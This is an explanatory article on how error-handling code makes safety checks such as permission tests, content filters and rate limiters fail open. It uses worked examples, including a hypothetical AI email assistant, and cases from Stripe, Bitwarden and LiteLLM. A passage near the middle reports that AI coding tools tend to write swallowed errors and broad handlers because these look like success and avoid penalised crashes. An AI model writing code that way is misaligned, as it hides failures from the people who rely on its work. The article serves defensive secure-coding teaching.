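# Exception handlers that bypass safety checks: how error handling turns a failed check into permission

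## What happens when a safety check itself breaks?

Most programs that do something risky first run a safety check, which is code that decides whether the risky step, called the protected action, may go ahead. A website checks whether a user has the right to delete a file before deleting it. A rate limiter counts the requests a customer has sent in the last minute and rejects any over the limit before the server processes them. A content filter examines a message before the program posts it.

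Safety checks are software, and they can break. A permission test may need a database that is offline. A rate limiter may lose its network connection to a shared counter. A filter may receive text in a format its programmer never considered. When a check breaks, it produces no decision, but the program will still either allow the action or refuse it. The outcome usually depends on a few lines of error-handling code, and the person who wrote them may have been thinking only about preventing a crash.

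### Exceptions and handlers

In many programming languages, an operation that cannot finish normally raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program until some code catches it. Kansas State University's *Exceptions Happen*, a page from an introductory programming textbook, compares this with the everyday sense of the word, a case that does not fit the rule, and adds that modern software may handle large numbers of exceptions each time it runs. Most of them are mundane. Here is one in Python:

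```python
try:
    age = int(answer)
except ValueError:
    age = None
print(age)
```

Python first attempts the line under `try`. If `answer` holds the text "42", `int` converts it to a number, Python skips the `except` block, and the last line prints 42. If `answer` holds "forty-two", `int` cannot convert it and raises a `ValueError`. Python abandons that line before storing anything in `age` and jumps to the `except` block, which is the handler. The handler sets `age` to `None`, Python's marker for "no value", and the program continues to the last line. Java and C# work the same way but use `catch` instead of `except`.

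This handler catches one kind of exception. A programmer can also write a broad handler, `except Exception:`, which catches nearly every kind, including faults that nobody foresaw. If a function has no handler for an exception, the exception passes up to the function that called it, then to that function's caller, and so on. If none of them catches it, the program usually crashes.

*Exceptions* (2025), a University of Wisconsin teaching chapter on secure coding, explains the risks of both failing to catch exceptions and catching them carelessly. One uncaught error can take down a whole system, and an attacker who learns how to trigger it can do so on purpose. But a handler that swallows an exception and does nothing hides the problem from every function further up the call stack. The chapter therefore prefers handlers for specific exceptions, though it says a server that runs continuously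 should consider a broad handler at the top level, where the code can report the error to the client and undo half-finished changes. It also says that Rust and Go, two newer languages, left out exceptions because programmers find them so hard to handle correctly. Functions in those languages return errors as ordinary values, but the caller must still decide what to do when a safety check returns one.

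### Three outcomes, two branches

A program typically acts on a safety check through an `if` statement, such as "if the user has permission, delete the file." The statement has two branches, but the check has three possible outcomes, which OWASP's *Fail Securely* lists as allow, disallow and exception. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security.) The program therefore has to treat an exception as either allow or disallow. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* describes the same constraint for requests that no access rule covers. The application "cannot remain neutral" and will permit or deny the request, whether or not a programmer explicitly chose which.

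A programmer can turn the exception into a yes or no inside the check, by catching it there and returning true or false, or in a handler around the code that calls the check. If the programmer does neither, the exception normally travels up past the protected action, which never runs. The user gets an error page, and the program has refused the action even though nobody planned a refusal. So when a fault ends in permission, somebody has usually written a handler that returns "yes" or a variable that starts out as "yes".

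OWASP recommends that an error in a safety check follow the same path through the code as a refusal. Functions with names like `isAuthorized()` or `validate()` should return false if an exception interrupts them. If a check instead passes exceptions to its caller, its programmers must make very clear what each one means.

The page illustrates the danger with a variable called `isAdmin`. The program sets it to true and enters a `try` block. There it runs other code that may fail, then looks up whether the user is an administrator and stores the answer in `isAdmin`. The exception handler only logs the exception. If the other code fails, the program never reaches the lookup, `isAdmin` stays true, and the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator. Changing the starting value to false fixes this.

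Nothing went wrong in the lookup itself, so someone reviewing only the lookup would find no fault in it. OWASP separates exceptions inside a security control from exceptions elsewhere that stop the program from calling the control or leave its variables with the wrong value.

### Fail open and fail closed

An electric door lock poses the same problem in hardware, because its designer must choose what happens when the power goes out. A lock that fails open needs current to stay locked, so a power cut releases the door. A lock that fails closed needs current to unlock, so during a power cut the door opens only with a mechanical key. Manufacturers sell both because the right choice depends on the door. A lock that fails closed on a building's only exit could trap people in a fire, while one that fails open on a storeroom admits anyone who can shut off the power.

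Software fails open if it allows the protected action when the safety check itself breaks, and fails closed if it refuses the action. Both terms apply only when the check breaks, so a content filter that finishes running but misjudges a message has not failed open.

"Fail-safe" can mean opposite things. In the lock trade, a "fail-safe" lock releases the door on failure to protect the people inside, while a "fail-secure" lock stays locked. Writers on computer security generally use "fail-safe" for a system that refuses access on failure. The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" avoid the confusion.

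Both policies have drawbacks. Suppose a company's permission database goes down for ten minutes. If the check fails closed, nobody can work during that time, even with permission, whereas if it fails open, everybody can do everything. Aircraft designers face a similar dilemma. An aircraft cannot respond to an engine fault by stopping, so they give it several engines with separate fuel supplies. Software can sometimes compromise by failing stale, which means that it keeps using the last data known to be good.

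### Fail-safe defaults

The usual advice is to refuse when in doubt. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it, under the name "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. The principle is that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions that grant it, rather than admit everyone except those on a list.

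It is better for a system to deny access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes in such a system are more likely to come to light. A mistake there tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains, so the operators find the fault quickly. If the system instead grants access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake tends to let in someone who should not have access and has no reason to report it.

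Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot enter through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The same door is closed to people entering but open to people leaving, so each action has its own safe default. A program with many protected actions may likewise need more than one default.

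The reasoning behind a default for requests that no rule covers also applies to a check that has crashed, although the two cases are different. A crashed check has not found a permission, and in a system built on permission the action needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review. On that reading, a team may let a check fail open if someone has reviewed the decision and can defend it. Similarly, OWASP advises developers to deny by default and says they should be able to justify each permission they grant. It adds that they should set the default explicitly, since a later version of a framework may change its built-in behaviour without the developers noticing.

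### The modern names: CWE-636 and A10

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this fault as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The entry covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options, such as using the most permissive access rules or the weakest encryption algorithm.

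MITRE writes that the weakness typically comes from a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping the product working to limit administration and support costs. One of the entry's examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine that should receive it. When an attacker floods the switch's address table, the switch may fall back to broadcasting every message to every machine. This keeps the network running but lets the attacker read the traffic.

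The definition covers some cases outside this subject, such as a fallback to weak encryption, which involves no permission. It also leaves out many handlers that fail open by mistake, because it refers to what a product's design requires. MITRE makes the same distinction between design and implementation in a note explaining why there were few public examples as of January 2008. It says that design flaws are hard to fix and rarely reported, and that most reported cases came from implementation errors. MITRE also advises analysts to look for a more specific entry before using this one, so a search for "CWE-636" will miss cases filed under neighbouring numbers.

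The second, more recent name comes from OWASP, which publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications every few years. Many companies use the list for training and audits. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) gave tenth place to a new category, A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which groups 24 CWE entries on improper error handling, logical errors, failing open and other problems caused by abnormal conditions.

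Failing open is a small part of it. Of the 24 entries in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, exactly one, CWE-636, carries the term in its name. A handful of others describe code that can produce the same result:

- CWE-390, detecting an error and taking no action
- CWE-396, catching a generic exception, which is the broad handler under its catalogue name
- CWE-280, improper handling of insufficient permissions
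- CWE-252, ignoring the value that a function returns

Much of the rest concerns other faults. Three entries deal with error messages or debugging code that reveal sensitive information, and a fourth with a missing custom error page. Other entries cover dividing by zero, following a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and leaving out a `break` in a `switch` statement. Some are so general that they could cover nearly any error-handling mistake. MITRE says it will work with OWASP to improve the selection.

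A figure for A10 as a whole is therefore poor evidence of how often checks fail open. OWASP collected data on more than 2.8 million applications and counted how many had at least one instance of each weakness. An application with a careless error page and one that grants administrator rights during a database outage would both count towards A10. OWASP also acknowledges that its data mainly reflect what the industry can test for automatically. The addition of A10 does show that OWASP now counts error handling among the main risks to web applications.

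### What "silent" means

A check fails open silently when the user, the operator and the tests all see normal behaviour. The University of Wisconsin chapter gives the example of a Java login function, modelled on code that its authors found in a real system during a security assessment. The function sets a variable, `loggedIn`, to true. It then computes a hash of the typed password (a scrambled form that is practically impossible to reverse), compares it with the stored hash, and sets `loggedIn` to false if the two differ. The exception handler around the comparison contains only the comment "This cannot happen, ignore".

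An attacker can cause an exception in the comparison by getting the program to call the function with the user name "admin" and a null password, meaning no value at all. The program then jumps to the empty handler, continues to the last line and returns true, which logs the attacker in as the administrator without a password.

To everyone else, the login page appears to work. It accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one, so tests of both cases would pass. The function keeps no record of the exception for the operator to find, and the attacker's login looks like any other successful login by "admin".

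A log entry makes the failure easier to notice, though perhaps not by much. The handler in OWASP's `isAdmin` example logs the exception, but the user still becomes an administrator. Somebody has to read the log and recognize that this error, among the harmless ones, disabled a check. In its 2025 list, OWASP rates good logging without alerts as nearly worthless for spotting security incidents.

A check that fails closed is much harder to overlook than one that fails open, because it blocks legitimate users, who complain. When a check fails open, complaints may even drop. For example, if a rate limiter loses its counter and lets every request through, customers it used to block get through, and the operator's charts show fewer refused requests than the day before.

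## How does an ordinary error handler turn a failure into permission?

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can send email on their behalf. The assistant's `send_email` function has three safety checks. A rate limit allows each user 50 emails a day, a permission test allows only recipients on the user's approved list, and a content filter on another server looks for passwords and other secrets in the text. The Python program below makes six common mistakes in handling errors from these checks. It leaves out some routine code, such as connecting to the database and updating the day's count.

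```python
def within_limit(user):
    try:
        usage = db.get_usage(user)
        return usage["sent_today"] < 50
    except Exception:
        return True

def check_permission(user, recipient):
    rules = db.get_rules(user)
    if recipient not in rules["may_email"]:
        raise NotAllowed(recipient)

def find_problems(text):
    try:
        reply = requests.post(FILTER_URL, json={"text": text}, timeout=5)
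        return reply.json().get("problems", [])
    except Exception:
        return []

def send_email(user, recipient, text):
    if not within_limit(user):
        return "refused: daily limit"

    try:
        check_permission(user, recipient)
    except Exception as error:
        log.warning("permission check: %s", error)

    blocked = False
    try:
        blocked = len(find_problems(text)) > 0
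    except Exception as error:
        log.warning("content filter: %s", error)
    if blocked:
        return "refused: content"

    mail.send(recipient, text)
    return "sent"
```

The programmer intended an email to reach `mail.send`, the protected action, only after passing three checks. `within_limit` fetches the user's record and compares the day's count with 50. `check_permission` does nothing if the recipient is on the approved list and otherwise raises `NotAllowed`, an exception the programmer created for refusals. `find_problems` sends the text to the filter and gets a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The `problems` field lists whatever the filter found, and `send_email` blocks the email if the list has anything in it.

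Each `except` block is there to stop a fault in one check from crashing the assistant, and each looks sensible enough by itself.

### Returning True in the handler

The rate limiter has the simplest mistake:

```python
except Exception:
    return True
```

`send_email` needs `True` or `False` from `within_limit`, so the handler has to return one. Most users send far fewer than 50 emails a day, so `True` is more likely to be correct when the count is unavailable. Returning `True` also means nobody loses an email because of a broken counter.

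`send_email` receives the same `True` whether `within_limit` counted the emails or failed to count them. Returning `True` may be reasonable while the database is down for a minute, but the handler does so for every exception, including those caused by bugs in the check. A misspelled variable name in `within_limit` would turn off the limit until somebody fixed it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes such a bug in a personal AI assistant that Wu built and operates. An automated tool added code to eight scripts but left out the `import` line it needed. All eight raised a `NameError`, Python's exception for a name it does not recognize. An exception handler caught the error and failed open, so the scripts skipped their new validation step. Every test still passed.

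### Logging the error and carrying on

The permission test has a handler that returns nothing:

```python
try:
    check_permission(user, recipient)
except Exception as error:
    log.warning("permission check: %s", error)
# the program continues here, towards mail.send
```

Python's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that once a handler finishes, the program continues after the whole `try` statement. The lines below therefore run even though they depended on the check. To stop the email, the handler would have to return from `send_email` or raise an exception.

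Programmers learn to write handlers like this one because they suit a lot of other code. Redis' *Error handling*, a guide for users of the Redis database, recommends "log and continue" for operations that are not critical. In its example, a program tries to save a value in a cache, a temporary store that makes later lookups faster. If the save fails, the program logs a warning and carries on, losing only some speed. The guide also recommends falling back to another source, such as the main database when the cache is down. The permission test in `send_email` has no other source, and it produces only a decision, so a program that carries on without that decision has skipped the test.

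Logging an exception can also be part of a safe handler. According to the Python tutorial, the most common way to handle `Exception` is to print or log the error and then raise it again so that the calling function can deal with it. The handler in `send_email` logs the error but omits the final `raise`.

### Setting a permissive default before the try

`send_email` sets `blocked` to `False` before it calls the filter. OWASP's `isAdmin` and the University of Wisconsin's `loggedIn` also start with permissive values. `isAdmin = true` looks alarming, but `blocked = False` looks like an ordinary starting value because nothing has blocked the email yet.

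The starting value of `blocked` matters if the filter fails on a long text and returns `"problems": null`, where `null` is JSON's marker for no value. Python converts `null` to `None`, which has no length, so `len(None)` raises an exception before the line assigns anything to `blocked`. The handler logs the error, but `blocked` is still `False`, so the email goes out.

A permissive default can have this effect without any `except` block:

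```python
def is_clean(text):
    clean = True
    try:
        clean = len(find_problems(text)) == 0
    finally:
        return clean
```

Python runs a `finally` block whether or not an exception occurs, and programmers normally use it for cleanup such as closing a file. But a `return` inside `finally` discards any exception in progress, so if the line under `try` fails, `is_clean` returns `True`. This happens even with the `KeyboardInterrupt` that Python raises when an operator presses Control-C, so trying to stop the assistant during the check could release the email. Someone searching the code for `except` would not find this function.

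### Catching the refusal along with the faults

`check_permission` raises `NotAllowed` when permission is denied. This is a reasonable design because an exception stops the caller automatically, whereas a caller that doesn't check a returned `False` would still send the email. But the handler in `send_email` catches every kind of exception, including `NotAllowed`. It logs the denial as a fault, and the program continues to `mail.send`.

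In this case, the check gives the right answer, but the program ignores it. This is worse than failing open, because the permission check never stops anyone, even when nothing has malfunctioned. *Mishandling of Errors And Exceptional Conditions Vulnerability*, a page from the security training company SecureFlag, gives an example in which a web application deletes a user's account. The handler catches `NotAuthorizedException`, prints that the user is not authorized, and lets the program go on to the deletion. The handler is written for that specific exception, so the programmer had foreseen the refusal and still did not stop the program.

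A handler for a family of exceptions can catch a refusal by accident. Python arranges exceptions in a hierarchy, and a handler for one class also catches every class derived from it. Suppose the programmer had used Python's own `PermissionError` to refuse, and had written this handler for network trouble:

```python
try:
    check_permission(user, recipient)   # refuses with PermissionError
except OSError:
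    log.warning("database unreachable")
```

Python's *Built-in Exceptions* lists `TimeoutError`, `ConnectionError` and `PermissionError` as subclasses of `OSError`. Catching `OSError` is therefore a natural way to handle database outages, but the same handler would also catch each refusal raised as a `PermissionError`, log it as an outage, and let the email go out.

The Redis library for Python has a similar problem. Its guide recommends catching `redis.ConnectionError` rather than all exceptions, and says that a program with the wrong password should stop. But in the source code, `AuthenticationError` is a subclass of `ConnectionError`. If an administrator changes the password and forgets to update a rate limiter, a handler that follows the guide's advice will treat the rejected login as a network problem, and may leave the limit off for weeks.

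A narrow handler can also catch too little. A handler for Redis's `ConnectionError` doesn't catch its `TimeoutError`, because the source code defines the two separately, although the Python edition of Redis's *Error handling* shows one as a subclass of the other. A handler for Python's built-in `TimeoutError` doesn't catch the Redis exception either, because the two classes are unrelated despite sharing a name. A programmer who has seen a few timeouts get past a carefully chosen handler may well give up and write `except Exception`.

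A separate handler for the refusal helps only if it comes before the general one. Python runs the first `except` clause that matches, so an `except NotAllowed` below an `except Exception` never runs.

### Treating an empty or missing result as "nothing wrong found"

This line in `find_problems` reads the filter's reply:

```python
return reply.json().get("problems", [])
```

The method `get` looks up a field and returns a substitute if the field is missing, in this case an empty list. Programmers often use it because many services omit empty fields. But the filter also uses an empty list to report that an email is clean. If the filter's operators rename the field to `findings`, the program will treat every email as clean, however many passwords the filter found. No exception occurs, so no handler runs and nothing is logged.

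The permission test, by contrast, refuses everybody when its list is empty, because it allows only recipients on a list of approved addresses. The filter's list contains reasons to refuse, so an empty one lets everything through. This is a small example of the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. When data is missing, code that looks for a permission refuses the action, whereas code that looks for an objection allows it.

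Wu reports two such faults in the assistant's internal audits, which examined the system rather than guarding individual actions but mishandled missing results in the same way. In one, a summary counted only the checks with the status "fail". Checks that had crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and reported no problems. In the other, the program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in a particular field, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code for each of these checks, which raised no errors, and recorded 67 passes.

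### Turning an error into an ordinary answer further down

`find_problems` has its own handler:

```python
except Exception:
    return []
```

Because the function always returns a list, its callers don't have to handle network errors. This is usually convenient for other programmers. Here, however, when the filter is unreachable, `send_email` receives the same empty list it would receive if the filter had found nothing.

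`send_email` also has a handler for filter errors, but for most faults it never runs, because `find_problems` has already caught the exception. Even if a programmer rewrites this outer handler to refuse the email, an unreachable filter will still let every email through. A reviewer who reads only `send_email` cannot see this, and in a larger program the two functions might be in different files or belong to different teams.

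The inner handler can also stop a sensible fix from working. Requests' *Quickstart*, the introduction to the Python library that `find_problems` uses for web requests, warns that the library will decode a reply even if the server marked it as a failure. It recommends calling `raise_for_status()`, which raises an exception for such replies. If the programmer added that call inside the `try` block, the handler would catch the exception and return an empty list.

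Several writers associate this style with AI coding tools. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, describes a function that should fetch a number from a database. If the query fails, the function logs a warning and returns 0 "so as not to break things", and the code that called it treats the 0 as a real result. The post attributes this to training that penalizes models for crashes and failed tests. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, suggests that swallowed errors and broad handlers are common because they look like success, while a crash looks like the worst possible failure. It also says that human programmers do not write such code as often, though they do write it, as in the University of Wisconsin's login function, which came from a real system.

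### Four faults, step by step

In each of the following cases, a user named Ana sends an email that breaks at least one of the company's rules.

Ana has already sent 50 emails today, and she writes to someone who is not on her approved list. The database is overloaded, so `get_usage` times out and raises a `TimeoutError`. The handler in `within_limit` returns `True`. `check_permission` queries the same database and fails with the same exception, which `send_email` logs before continuing. The filter still works and finds nothing wrong with the text, so the email goes out. The overload disabled the limit and permission checks because both depend on the same database.

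On another day, a colleague renames the database field `sent_today` to `sent_count`. Ana sends her fifty-first email, this time to an approved address. The expression `usage["sent_today"]` raises a `KeyError`, Python's exception for a missing entry, and `within_limit` returns `True`. Unlike a timeout, which ends when the database recovers, this fault leaves every user without a limit until somebody corrects the code.

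Next, Ana pastes a password into an email while the filter's server is failing. The server sends a web page that reads "502 Bad Gateway" instead of a verdict. The Requests library does not treat this as an error, because the server did reply. `reply.json()` then raises an exception when it tries to decode the page, which is not JSON. The handler in `find_problems` returns an empty list, so the password goes out. If the server had sent its error message in JSON, as many do, the decoding would have worked. `get` would have found no field named `problems` and supplied the empty list without any exception.

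Finally, with everything working, Ana emails someone who is not on her list. `check_permission` raises `NotAllowed`, and `send_email` logs the exception and sends the email.

| Fault | Rule the email breaks | Rate limit | Permission test | Content filter | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database timeout | Daily limit and approved list | "Yes", from the handler | No answer; the program logs the error and continues | Finds nothing | Sent |
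| Renamed field | Daily limit | "Yes", from the handler | Allows | Finds nothing | Sent |
| Error page from the filter | No passwords | Allows | Allows | "Nothing found", from the handler | Sent |
| Real denial, raised as an exception | Approved list | Allows | Refuses; the program logs the refusal and continues | Finds nothing | Sent |

In all four cases `send_email` returns "sent", which is true, and the assistant has nothing unusual to report to Ana. The log contains no entry for the renamed field or the error page. It contains one warning for the timeout and one for the denial. Both begin with "permission check:", so an operator skimming the log could easily mistake the denial for another timeout.

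### The same faults in JavaScript and Go

JavaScript programs can make nearly all the same mistakes. This version of the content filter logs the error and carries on:

```javascript
async function sendEmail(recipient, text) {
  try {
    const reply = await fetch(FILTER_URL, { method: "POST", body: text });
    const verdict = await reply.json();
    if (verdict.blocked) return "refused";
  } catch (error) {
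    console.error(error.message);
  }
  await mail.send(recipient, text);
  return "sent";
}
```

A `catch` block that only prints the error is standard in teaching examples. MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, has one in its introduction to `fetch`, the function that JavaScript programs use to request data from a server. It does no harm there because the function ends after the `catch` block, but in `sendEmail` the line after the block sends the email.

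According to MDN's *Window* reference page for `fetch`, the function reports a failure only when the request itself fails, for instance because of a network error. If the server replies with an error status such as 404 or 504, `fetch` succeeds, and the programmer has to check the status separately. If the error page is in JSON, the program would therefore go on to read `verdict.blocked`. When an object lacks a field, JavaScript supplies the value `undefined` instead of raising an exception. An `if` statement treats `undefined` as false, so the program sends the email and prints nothing. A renamed field has the same effect. In Python, the programmer had to ask for this behaviour by using `get`.

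In Go, a function returns its error as a second value next to the result. A programmer who does not want to examine the error can assign it to an underscore, which discards it:

```go
problems, _ := findProblems(text)
if len(problems) > 0 {
    return errRefused
}
return mail.Send(recipient, text)
```

When a Go function fails, it conventionally returns an empty value along with the error. For a list, that is a list of length zero, so a broken filter again looks like a clean email. The permission test comes out differently:

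```go
allowed, _ := mayEmail(user, recipient)
if !allowed {
    return errRefused
}
```

In Go, the empty value for a yes-or-no result is `false`. If `mayEmail` fails and follows the convention, `allowed` is false and the program refuses. The programmer was equally careless in both cases, but only one fails open. If somebody renamed the variable `denied` and reversed the test to match, the permission test would fail open too.

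### When nobody catches the exception

Deleting all four handlers from the Python program would stop it from sending the email in every row of the table, because each exception would end `send_email` before Python reaches `mail.send`. The timeout and the `KeyError` would end it at the first check. The error page would end it at the filter, and `NotAllowed` would end it at the permission test, as the programmer intended. The program would still send the email after one fault, the error message in JSON, because `get` turns that message into an empty list without raising an exception.

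In the University of Wisconsin's login function, an exception in the password comparison lets the attacker in. A database failure does not, because the line that fetches the stored password comes just before the `try` block. Moving that line into the block might look like an improvement, since the handler would cover more code, but any database failure would then let the attacker in too.

So a program with no error handling can be safer than one with a lot of it, at least for the protected action. But a fault in a minor check then stops the whole operation. While the database is down, Ana cannot send even a harmless email to an approved colleague. If the exception also escapes the code that called `send_email`, the assistant may crash and stop unrelated work too. Programmers reasonably add handlers to prevent this.

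A refusal of this kind is also fragile, because nobody chose it and nothing in the code shows that it matters. A programmer who receives a crash report naming `within_limit` will probably see a reliability bug. The quickest fix is to wrap the failing lines in `try` and return `True` if they raise an exception. This stops the crashes, but the limit no longer applies during a fault. Returning `False` would also stop the crashes and would preserve the refusal.

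For an uncaught exception to block the protected action, the check must also run before that action and in the same line of execution. If the assistant sent the email first and scanned it afterwards, a crash in the scan would come too late to stop the email. If the scan ran in a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, an exception would end that thread while the main program carried on. If the scan were a separate script, its crash would reach the main program only as an exit code, a number that the main program must interpret.

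## Why are rate limiters written to let requests through when they fail?

Nearly every request to a large web service passes through a rate limiter, so an uncaught exception in the limiter can take down the whole service. Engineers therefore often make limiters fail open. This makes sense when the limiter protects servers from overload. But programmers also use limiters to stop attackers from guessing passwords and login codes, and failing open then removes that defence.

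### One counter for many servers

A large service uses a load balancer to spread incoming requests across many servers. If each server kept its own count, a customer allowed 100 requests a minute could send 100 to every server. The servers therefore share one count, often in Redis, an in-memory database that normally responds within a few milliseconds.

The simplest shared limiter counts requests, and the server refuses them once the count passes the limit. GitHub's old limiter worked out a key for each request and added one to the number under that key, or set it to 1 if there was none (GitHub, 2021). At GitLab, the key includes the current period, which is almost always one minute, according to GitLab's *Redis Cluster RateLimiting Service*. Each period therefore starts a new count, and Redis deletes the old ones.

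The payments company Stripe uses a slightly more elaborate method, the token bucket, which Tarjan explains in *Scaling your API with rate limiters*. Each customer has a bucket of tokens that refills at a steady rate. Every request takes one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In Tarjan's sample code for the article (ptarjan, 2017), a bucket holds 500 tokens and gains 100 a second. A customer who has been idle can send 500 requests at once, but then must slow to 100 a second.

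A short script inside Redis counts each customer's tokens. It reads how many the customer had at the last request, adds 100 for each second since then up to a maximum of 500, and removes one if any are available. Redis runs the script without interruption, so two servers cannot both take the last token.

If Redis has no record of a customer, the script assumes the customer's bucket is full. This is normally correct, because a record expires ten seconds after the customer's last request and a bucket refills in five seconds. But if Redis restarts with its memory empty, every customer gets a full bucket, and no exception occurs.

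With this design, every server must query Redis before allowing or rejecting a request. *Scaling a High-traffic Rate Limiting Stack with Redis Cluster*, an engineer's account of Stripe's system, reports that each request went through many limiters, each limiter sent Redis several commands, and a single Redis machine handled tens to hundreds of thousands of operations a second.

### Stripe's advice to fail open

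Tarjan advises "catching exceptions at all levels" so that the service keeps working if Redis goes down or the limiter has a bug. The sample code is in Ruby, where `rescue` does the job of Python's `except`. Its main function looks roughly like this in Python:

```python
def check_rate_limit(user):
    try:
        allowed = take_token(user)      # runs the script in Redis
    except RedisError as error:
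        print("Redis failed:", error)
        return                          # the request goes ahead
    if not allowed:
        raise RateLimitError(429)       # 429 means "too many requests"
```

The function refuses a request by raising an exception, so returning normally allows it. According to a comment in the original, the handler is there because traffic should not depend on Redis. The comment also includes an instruction to set an alert in case failures happen too often, and an observed failure rate of 0.01%.

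The handler avoids one of the mistakes in the email assistant. It catches only Redis errors, and the refusal comes after the `try` statement, so the handler cannot suppress it. Tarjan's written advice also covers bugs in the limiter, which this code does not handle. Following that advice would take a second, broader handler around the function, which would have to let `RateLimitError` propagate.

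The Ruby original has its own bug. Its exception handler joins the text "Redis failed: " to the exception object with a plus sign, which raises a `TypeError` in current versions of Ruby. That new exception would escape the handler and stop the request, so code meant to fail open would fail closed. The accompanying tests send 500 requests, confirm that the next one is refused, and check the refill a second later, but they never make Redis fail.

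The case for failing open is that losing a limiter for a few minutes on an ordinary day only gives the servers some extra work, whereas a limiter that fails closed at a payments company such as Stripe stops everyone from taking payments. According to Tarjan, Stripe's main limiter rejected millions of requests in a month, many of them from customers' runaway test scripts. Another limiter holds back less important requests to reserve capacity for payments. Tarjan says this second limiter rejected only a few requests that month, which Stripe could have handled, although it had prevented outages in other months.

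### When the surge breaks the limiter

A failure rate of 0.01% is negligible if the failures are scattered, with one request in 10,000 escaping the limit. But the same average could also come from a single 53-minute outage each year, during which there would be no limit.

Stripe's rate limiters failed more often when traffic surged. Its servers stopped waiting for Redis after about a tenth of a second, and the overloaded Redis machine produced a constant low level of errors. Most of the time this did little harm. But when customers running aggressive data-collection programs sent far more requests than their limits allowed, Redis errors increased and the limiters let much of the excess traffic through to the main database, parts of which became almost unusable. *Scaling a High-traffic Rate Limiting Stack with Redis Cluster* describes how Stripe solved the problem by spreading the work over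 ten Redis machines.

Even a limiter that only protects capacity can fail open when it is most needed, because the traffic it should hold back can also overload it. Stripe kept the policy of failing open but made the failures rarer. Operators can also measure how much traffic gets through during failures. Envoy, a program that relays traffic between services, keeps a count called `failure_mode_allowed`, which Envoy's *Rate limit* defines as requests that were allowed through despite an error in the rate limit service.

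### Bitwarden skips the limit, LiteLLM asks another database

The password manager Bitwarden limits how many requests its server accepts from one internet address, using a count kept in Redis. In its code as of June 2025, the server skips the limit if it is not connected to Redis or if Redis has recently failed too many times. Otherwise it looks up the count, and if the reply times out or the connection breaks, the server records the failure and lets the request through. According to a comment in the code, the standard version of this code would raise an exception and end every request while Redis was down.

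Bitwarden's server skips the limit by returning a count of zero, so the rest of the limiter treats the address as having sent no requests. The code does this for every rule, whether the rule protects capacity or slows down guessing, though Bitwarden may have other defences against guessing.

Bitwarden's *Rate Limiting Improvements (#2231)* introduced this behaviour, with a threshold of ten timeouts. At first the server handled only timeouts and logged no warning for them. *Catch redis connection exception (#3582)* later added handling for connection errors and a warning. But once failures reach the threshold, the server stops trying Redis for a while, which turns the limit off completely. During that time it logs only debug messages, which many live systems discard.

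Jaffer, in *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures*, says that a slow Redis does more damage than a dead one to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes companies' requests to AI models. A dead Redis produces an error at once, so a handler can act, but a slow one may keep each request waiting for 20 to 30 seconds before raising an exception. With more than 100 copies of the gateway running, requests pile up, then all reach the main database at once and overwhelm it.

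LiteLLM's remedy is a circuit breaker, code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. After five failures in a row, the gateway stops contacting Redis and checks limits against Postgres, its main database. After 60 seconds it tries Redis again and resumes using it if that works. Jaffer says that limits stay in force throughout, though the load on the database is somewhat higher. The breaker has been on by default since version 1.82.0.

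This avoids both the outage and the missing limit if Postgres is healthy and can handle the extra load. If Postgres fails too, the gateway still has to either allow or refuse requests.

### Limiting load and limiting guesses

Mozilla runs a single rate-limiting service for its user accounts. Its *Rate limiting* lists separate limits for password attempts, security code attempts, and outgoing emails and text messages. By default, someone can try ten codes in 15 minutes for a given account and internet address. These limits exist because a short code is safe only if an attacker gets few guesses. They have little to do with server load, since even a thousand attempts would hardly strain a modern server.

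Suppose a website sends a six-digit code that stays valid for ten minutes, and an attacker tries to guess it without repeating a guess. If the rate limiter allows five tries a minute, the attacker gets 50 guesses at a million possible codes, a 0.005% chance of success. If the limiter fails open and the site can answer 100 tries a second, the attacker gets 60,000 guesses, a 6% chance.

| Limit on guesses | Guesses in ten minutes | Chance of finding the code |
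|---|---|---|
| Five a minute | 50 | 0.005% |
| At most 100 failures in a row | 100 | 0.01% |
| None, at 100 tries a second | 60,000 | 6% |

The middle row uses the limit on failed attempts in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a standard from the US government's standards agency. Codes sent to a separate device, such as a phone, must have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. After 100 consecutive failures, the site must disable that way of logging in until the user sets it up again. Sending a new code must not reset the count, because an attacker could then keep requesting codes to get more guesses. Without any limit, an attacker who made 60,000 guesses at each new six-digit code would have a better than even chance of guessing one correctly after twelve codes, or two hours.

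A rate of 100 tries a second is realistic. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, describes how researchers guessed the six-digit codes that Microsoft asks for after a password. Microsoft allowed ten failures per login session, but the researchers could open new sessions quickly and guess in many sessions at once. Each code worked for about three minutes, which gave them a 3% chance of guessing it. That implies about 30,000 guesses, or 170 a second. After 70 minutes, their chance of having guessed a valid code passed 50%, and the account's owner received no alert. Microsoft deployed a permanent fix in October 2024.

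That flaw came from an inadequate limit, not from an error handler. Other products have had no limit at all. OSV's *CVE-2026-85237* (2026) records unlimited guesses at emailed codes in MISP, a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. GCVE lists a similar flaw in the project-management tool Plane, where the code replaces a password. When a limiter fails open, an otherwise sound product also has no limit until someone repairs the limiter.

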